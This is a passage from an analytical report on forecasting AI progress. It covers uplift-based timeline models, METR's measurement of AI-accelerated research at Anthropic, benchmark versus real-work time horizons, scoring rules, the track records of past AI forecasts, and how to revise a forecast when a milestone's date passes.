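The simplest version of the new method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, because an AI that gives no help has an uplift of 1. So the excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

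time needed = 5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
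| Target 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The target affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months. This is a big advantage over time horizons, for which one forecaster set the target at a month and a half and another at ten years. The present uplift matters most when it is low. METR's trial gives an excess of 0.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and starting there requires more than four extra doublings to reach his starting point.

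The doubling time is based mainly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over normal speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

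The forecasters argue that exaggeration by the staff wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it had been getting worse. That is true if staff exaggerate the excess over 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by a constant factor. Dividing both survey results by 1.2, for example, gives 1.04 and 3.33 and shortens the doubling time from two months to 1.2, so the exaggeration would have made growth look slower than it was. But if engineers became more enthusiastic between the surveys, growth was slower than it looked.

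The group also used revenue and time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without seeing the other results.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far came from inside Anthropic, where METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held around 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free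 use of its models for the work.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic's current pace of progress is twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

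That wider range is sensible because the result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, so part of the increase was catching up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

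METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration applied to October 2026, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

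METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. The removed evidence included METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to proceed. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full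 version of METR's work.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

METR's estimate covers the whole company's progress, so it isn't directly comparable with coding uplift. Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress.

Since AI speeds up only the search for better methods, that search has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. It takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of the search rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to become about ten times as productive.

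Cotra found a tenfold gain surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls on the company's chat system. The match is less impressive given the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If half of progress comes from better methods and AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, METR's central estimate implies that researchers are about 6 times as productive, without the allowance for used-up ideas. Under the same assumptions, its low estimate of 1.3 implies that they are about 2 times as productive, and its high estimate of 3 implies about 15 times. This range is wide enough to be consistent with either the staff's figure or the much more modest guesses of outsiders.

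According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs, an uplift of 12 in October would put the Automated Coder in February 2027, so a forecaster has to decide how far to trust the polls before using the model.

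### Does any of this measure real work?

The technologist Ramez Naam bases his case against benchmarks on his figures for time horizons on real research tasks, which are 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google at 80% success. The time horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous tasks and for faults in the tools. Part of the remaining gap comes from the people METR uses for comparison, who are skilled but new to the project. Someone who knows the code well might finish in as little as a tenth of the time, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could take the company's own engineer one hour. This could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work.

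A task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty unless you know what kind of task it is. In March 2026, Cotra thought AIs already had time horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a compiler, while their measured horizon on METR's broader suite was 12 hours.

OpenAI's figures support Naam's view that the gap is growing at 80% success, but not clearly at 50%. They include success rates for March and October on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of results gives these rough horizons:

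| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Each curve rests on only two results, so the exact values are unreliable. But the pattern makes sense if AIs are getting much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions. Forecasters would conclude that progress on real work was roughly keeping up with progress on METR's tasks if they chose the 50% horizon, but that it had stalled if they chose the 80% horizon.

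METR's findings at Anthropic can be right even if Naam is right too. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and an assistant doesn't have to be reliable to save time. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to do a task, but only ten minutes to give it to an AI and check the result. If the AI succeeds half the time and the engineer does the task by hand when it fails, the engineer spends 70 minutes on average, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

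That doesn't help a company that wants to replace the engineer, who still has to find the failures and do those tasks by hand. So Naam's figures are a serious problem for forecasts of full automation, even where AI is already speeding up research a great deal. AI may still take over such work soon. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, which would take less than three years at one doubling every five months, but much longer at the recent pace of the 80% horizon.

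Naam wants every leading company to publish success rates by task length, as OpenAI has. A forecaster could then write a guess such as "By December 2027, OpenAI's agents will complete 80% of the research tasks that take a person four to eight hours." The success rate would measure AI on real work, and it has plenty of room to rise, since it was 35% in October 2026. The forecaster would also need to specify which version of OpenAI's method to use, because the company changed how it calculates the figures between September and November 2026.

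## How accurate have stated guesses about AI been?

When a deadline passes, the judge decides whether the event happened. A forecaster who gave a probability also wants to know how good the probability was, and the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. For example, Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance and read Anthropic's prediction as implying 50%.

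| | Forecaster who said 6% | Forecaster who said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.06 − 1)² = 0.88 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| It doesn't happen | (0.06 − 0)² = 0.004 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 6% gets a nearly perfect score if the event doesn't happen and a very bad one if it does. Over many such events, saying 6% each time scores better than saying 50% as long as fewer than 28% of them happen.

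Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by stating a number they don't believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q.

Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always saying 50%, so 0.25 is a useful baseline. The rewritten 40-hour guess gives a 50% probability, so it will score 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster would have learned more by also giving, say, a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2025 and an 85% chance by the end of 2028.

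### Ranges and milestones that haven't arrived

If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, the truth should fall inside about 80% of them. Checking this takes many ranges. With only ten, the truth will fall inside six or fewer about one time in eight, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Forecasts about AI also tend to miss together, because one surprisingly good model can push a dozen test scores above their ranges at once.

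Counting hits alone would reward very wide ranges, so statisticians also have a score that adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. Lower scores are better, and for an 80% range the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. Suppose one forecaster's range runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2044, and another's from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2030, they score 17 and 4. If it arrives at the end of 2035, the wide range still scores 17, but the narrow one scores 4 + 10 × 3 = 34.

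Until a milestone arrives, a forecaster can score only the years that have passed. The invented distribution near the start gave a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 28% by the end of 2028. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, those two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.08. A sceptic who gave 1% and 2% scores almost zero and looks like the better forecaster, even if the milestone arrives a month later.

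Grading forecasts early can also favour people who predicted fast progress. If someone predicts that AI will reach a certain test score in 2030 and it does so in 2026, we know right away that the forecast was too slow, but we can't know that it was too fast until 2030. So the errors found before the forecast dates will mostly be predictions that were too slow.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

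*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Experts made 62 of these 95 predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

The experts often disagreed by fifty years. About a third of them (21 of 62) predicted that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. It didn't hold up, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

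The 15 failures don't show that forecasters were too optimistic in general. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, while predictions with later dates could not yet be proved wrong. Someone who gave the common answer of "16 to 25 years" in 2012 would have named 2028 to 2037, which looks quite reasonable today. But people had been giving that answer for decades, and anyone who always says "about 20 years" will eventually be right.

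Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions of human-level AI looked just like amateurs' predictions. They blame a lack of feedback. People become good at judging things when they quickly learn whether they were right, and almost nobody who made these predictions ever found out.

### Researchers' forecasts, milestone by milestone

Forecasts of smaller milestones provide feedback sooner. In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 published AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. She repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. In June 2023, Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table shows some of the milestones.

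| Milestone | Median in 2016 survey | Median in 2022 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |

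The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count, their guesses were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the range they had given.

The 2022 group did much worse. Nine of the 32 milestones had arrived by June 2023, eight of them before the date by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 would ever arrive that early. All nine also arrived before the group's median dates, but that alone means little because the earliest median was 2024, so any milestone reached by June 2023 had to be early.

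Three of the nine milestones had already been met when the researchers answered, so the question may have confused them. The five milestones that ChatGPT met are a fairer test. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed. Because one product met all five, this is closer to one big surprise than to five separate mistakes.

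Alexander suspects that the researchers picked a length of time that sounded right for a hard problem. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's date moved back by three years. If a researcher answers "in about six years" in both surveys and the milestone arrives one year after the second, the first answer is off by about one year and the second by about five.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016, Grace asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the median answer was 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138.

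### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, might do better than researchers who rarely make forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Over four months they worked in teams, wrote down their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

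| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad forecast is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts get 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

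The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But the typical individual was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The questions suited these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

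Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people compete on accuracy, did better against a different simple rule, which estimated each event's chance from how often similar events had happened before. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, in which Metaculus beat this rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. So the site's AI forecasts were informative, but less so than its forecasts on other subjects, unless the AI questions were harder.

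### What 2026 looked like from 2021

The best-known successful forecast about AI, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, contains almost no probabilities. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, as a story in which he guessed each year's events by building on the year before. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

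Kokotajlo correctly predicted that programs trained to predict text would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and then turn into agents. He expected revenue to cover training runs costing over $100 million by 2023, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and no growth in GDP from AI. The actual number of users was in the billions. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, which came in 2022, two years earlier than he expected.

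He was wrong about several other things:

- He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps.
- He thought new chip factories would end the chip shortage in 2024, when it actually got worse.
- He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that parts of his 2021 story had too few numbers to grade properly. Many others speculated about AI that year, and people still discuss his story because it came true. Even so, it predicted a series of developments in roughly the right order, which would be hard to do by luck alone.

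Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the correct guesses were mostly technical and the wrong ones mostly political or cultural. *AI 2027* shows a similar split, since its prediction that China would merge its AI companies by mid-2026 did not come true. Nardo expects politics and economics to matter more from now on, so good technical forecasters may become less reliable guides to how AI will go.

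A longer record gives this some support. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. If partial successes count as half, the predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Policy, at 67%, doesn't fit the pattern, but there were only six policy predictions and four each on geopolitics and investment.

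Many of the failed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2023, for example, the writers predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several numbers for the end of 2025, and 421 replied. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. The table uses the results Epoch AI published.

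| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
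| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some scores changed while people were answering, because OpenAI announced its o3 model that December.

Revenue was the worst miss among the measures of AI's progress. One cause was the stale starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. But even from that figure, the doubling or tripling that many forecasters expected would have given at most $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

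The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% every time would score. Three questions are too few to draw conclusions from, but the forecasters clearly did better at extending benchmark trends than at predicting these ratings.

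Ajeya Cotra ranked third out of 421 forecasters but expected only $17 billion of revenue. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. She had thought people usually made the opposite mistake, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI would be.

Some predictions for 2025 greatly overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%. Other predictions underestimated progress, and people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later.

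### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in its *Introducing LEAP*. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

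AI also quickly approached the panel's forecast for METR's time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the experts, the superforecasters and the public gave medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the best 80% horizon by the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. AI had by then made nearly all of the progress expected by December.

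*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, one of the most accurate forecasts on Todd's list, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

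Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. "Slightly" is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as they predicted. Kokotajlo says that Dario Amodei and some others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI to exist already.

In August 2025, Todd forecast faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated progress in mathematics and programming. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 6 hours for the 80% time horizon was much closer. Of the five outcomes Todd formally forecast, three fell within the predicted ranges or were on course to, and the forecasts for the other two were far too low.

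Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, Todd had been thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%, so a score that seems to be barely moving can soon rise rapidly.

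Todd published the comparison in October, before most of the forecasts for 2026 were due, so it could show that AI had already beaten a forecast for December but not that AI had fallen short of one. Todd's most optimistic forecast, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may still turn out too high. The cautious forecasters will therefore probably look a little more accurate once the year's final results are in. The picture won't change much on the benchmarks, where AI passed some forecasts years early. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year also seemed clearly too conservative.

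Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

### The 2054 forecast

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, Katja Grace's group asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other significant open problems.

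Grace's 2016 survey looked so accurate in 2023 partly because some of its forecasts could not yet be graded. For example, researchers in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. Nobody could grade either forecast in 2023.

Some people were much closer, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy". Todd, whose forecasts were usually bolder than the experts', gave such progress only a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

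*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast (lower is better). The event came 14 years before the deadline, but the Brier score doesn't account for how early an event happens. Measuring that would have required asking the experts about several dates, including 2026.

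### Are people's ranges too narrow?

Surprises like this do the most damage to forecasts that didn't allow for them. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of them, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*).

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, tests these ranges without waiting for the answers. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, people's ranges were so narrow and scattered that any possible answer will fall outside at least half of them, when it should fall outside only a tenth. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question, although respondents could have avoided it by answering "0% to 100%".

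This evidence is unusually solid because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. But it comes from readers of one website, most of whom probably had little practice at giving ranges. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the true answer half the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time, which gives a rough measure of how large the error is.

Overconfidence also helps to explain the mixed results for 2025. People who give narrow ranges will miss in both directions when AI progresses about as fast as most people expect, but nearly all of them will underestimate progress when it speeds up. The errors of 2026 therefore don't show that forecasters will always underestimate progress, since they erred in both directions in 2025.

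### Does success on short questions carry over to long ones?

Readers mostly want to know whose guesses about AGI to trust, but nobody has a track record of predicting it. The obvious substitute is to trust whoever has most accurately answered questions about the next year or two.

The 2022 tournament gives little support for this. Its forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. But this was a weak test, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and the groups differed very little in accuracy.

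On the AI questions alone, the experts beat the superforecasters, and they also expected advanced AI sooner. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives median dates of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts' greater accuracy is a reason to lean towards their date, but not a strong one, since only nine of the experts who gave a date specialised in AI. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

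A deeper problem with judging timelines by benchmark forecasts is that two people could make identical, correct forecasts for next year's tests and still disagree just as much about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. Consistent with this, people with short and long timelines did about equally well in the AI Digest survey.

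AI forecasters may face the same limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. A forecaster's good record on one kind of question did not fully carry over to another, even over similar periods.

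Kokotajlo's story is the best evidence that such guesses can be accurate, because it covered the next five years and got the main technical steps right. Asked how much weight his record should carry, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI taking over AI research, so it may be the harder forecast.

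The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists by then. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has said so, they will score 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, both will score below 0.01, and the result will be almost no help in judging which group was right about later decades.

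## How should a guess be revised when it proves wrong?

After a guess is scored, the forecaster has to decide what to guess next. In the simplest case, a date passes without the milestone being reached, and nobody has learned anything else about how close it is.

### When the median date passes

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a forecaster gives a milestone a median date of 1 July 2029, and that day comes without the milestone arriving. Half of the original probability was on dates that have now passed, so the forecaster has to discard it and scale up the other half to 100%. The new median splits that remaining half into two quarters, so it falls at the 75th percentile of the original forecast (50% + 25%).

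This requires only a number the forecaster could have published at the start, not a new judgement. The shape of the original distribution determines how far away that number is. The three shapes below all have a median of 2.5 years.

| Shape of the forecast | New median | Further wait | Next wait, if that date passes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of one year | March 2030 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
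| Lognormal, with a sigma of 0.8 | April 2031 | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Exponential | January 2032 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The normal distribution is the bell curve, whose 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the median. It suits a milestone that resembles a building project, where the forecaster knows roughly how much work is left and completion is as likely to come a year early as a year late. Some of that work gets done in each month that passes without the milestone, so the expected wait keeps shrinking.

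In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so errors multiply instead of adding. This shape suits a forecaster who thinks the work could easily take half or twice as long as expected. With a median of 2.5 years and a sigma of 0.8, there is about a 68% chance that the wait is between 1.1 and 5.6 years, and the 75th percentile is 2.5 × e^(0.67 × 0.8), or about 4.3 years. If the milestone is already late, it is probably one of the slow ones, so the expected remaining wait grows.

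The exponential distribution assumes the same chance of arrival every month (here about 2.3%), however long people have been trying. The chance that the milestone has not yet been reached halves every 2.5 years, so it falls to 25% after five years. This would suit a milestone that depends on one lucky discovery, since a month without the discovery is then no sign that it is closer or further away.

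A forecaster can revise a forecast before its median date. If the event hasn't happened by a date to which the forecast gave probability p, the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave probability (1 + p) ÷ 2. The invented distribution near the start of the report gave a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and had its median in October 2030. If two years passed without arrival, the median at the end of 2028 would move to the original forecast's 64th percentile, around the end of August 2032.

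### When is "still 2.5 years away" an evasion?

A forecaster who says in July 2029 that the milestone is still 2.5 years away may be following the rule exactly. If the original forecast was exponential, it also gave a 24% chance of arrival in the first year and a 25% chance of a wait longer than five years. Someone who published those numbers in 2027 can repeat the 2.5-year estimate without contradicting the original forecast.

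Someone who published the normal forecast would have a new median of January 2032, although in 2027 they were more than 99% sure that the milestone would arrive before then. They may have good reasons for the later date, but they have to admit that the old forecast was badly wrong.

If the forecaster gave only a median, readers have to look at the reasoning behind it. A guess based on a trend has checkpoints, so if the deadline passes without the predicted event, the forecaster still knows how much progress AI has made. Suppose the guess required the time horizon to double 5.3 times in 30 months, and only half of those doublings happened. At the same pace, the other half will take another 30 months. "Still 2.5 years away" is then a sensible estimate, but the forecaster should say that progress has been half as fast as expected.

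A forecaster who assumes that AI has a constant chance of arriving each year can repeat the same guess after a year without it, but this becomes harder to justify as such years accumulate. Under an exponential forecast with a median of 2.5 years, the chance that AI hasn't arrived after ten years is 1 in 16, so anyone who has repeated that guess for a decade should suspect that the true median is longer. With a median of 20 years, the chance that it hasn't arrived after 60 years is 1 in 8. Experts who for decades expected human-level AI in about 20 years could therefore have had bad luck, though few of them argued that the chance was constant.

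### Doubt about the model

Forecasters are usually unsure which shape of distribution is right, and a predicted date that passes without the milestone being reached is also evidence about the shape. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 65% chance that today's methods are enough to reach the milestone, in which case the wait is exponential with a median of 1.5 years, and a 35% chance that something new is needed, in which case the median is 10 years. The overall median is then 2.5 years.

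After 2.5 years without the milestone, the forecaster asks how likely the wait was in each world:

- Fast world: 2^(−2.5/1.5) = 0.315
- Slow world: 2^(−2.5/10) = 0.841

Bayes' rule multiplies each world's original weight by how well it predicted what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new weight of fast world = (0.65 × 0.315) ÷ (0.65 × 0.315 + 0.35 × 0.841) ≈ 41%

The new overall median is about 4.2 years further off, in September 2033. The expected wait within each world hasn't changed, since both waits are exponentially distributed, so the delay comes entirely from the forecaster now thinking the slow world more likely. After five quiet years, the fast world's weight would be 21%, and the median would be 6.9 years further off.

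If a forecaster's median guess was 2.5 years and the event hasn't happened by then, a new guess of 4.2 more years is consistent with the original forecast, though it may look confused. The original 75th percentile was 6.7 years, which becomes the new median once the first 2.5 years are ruled out.

Bayes' rule can only shift weight between the worlds on the list. If the milestone is late for a reason that belongs to neither world, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, the fast world still loses weight. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) analyses this problem. Someone who applies Bayes' rule strictly will end up confident in whichever of their models is closest to the truth, even if all of them are wrong. The paper proposes a more cautious way of updating, which limits the damage and still eventually leads to the right model if it is on the list. People need to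 be more cautious as they gather more observations, because strict updating makes them ever more confident.

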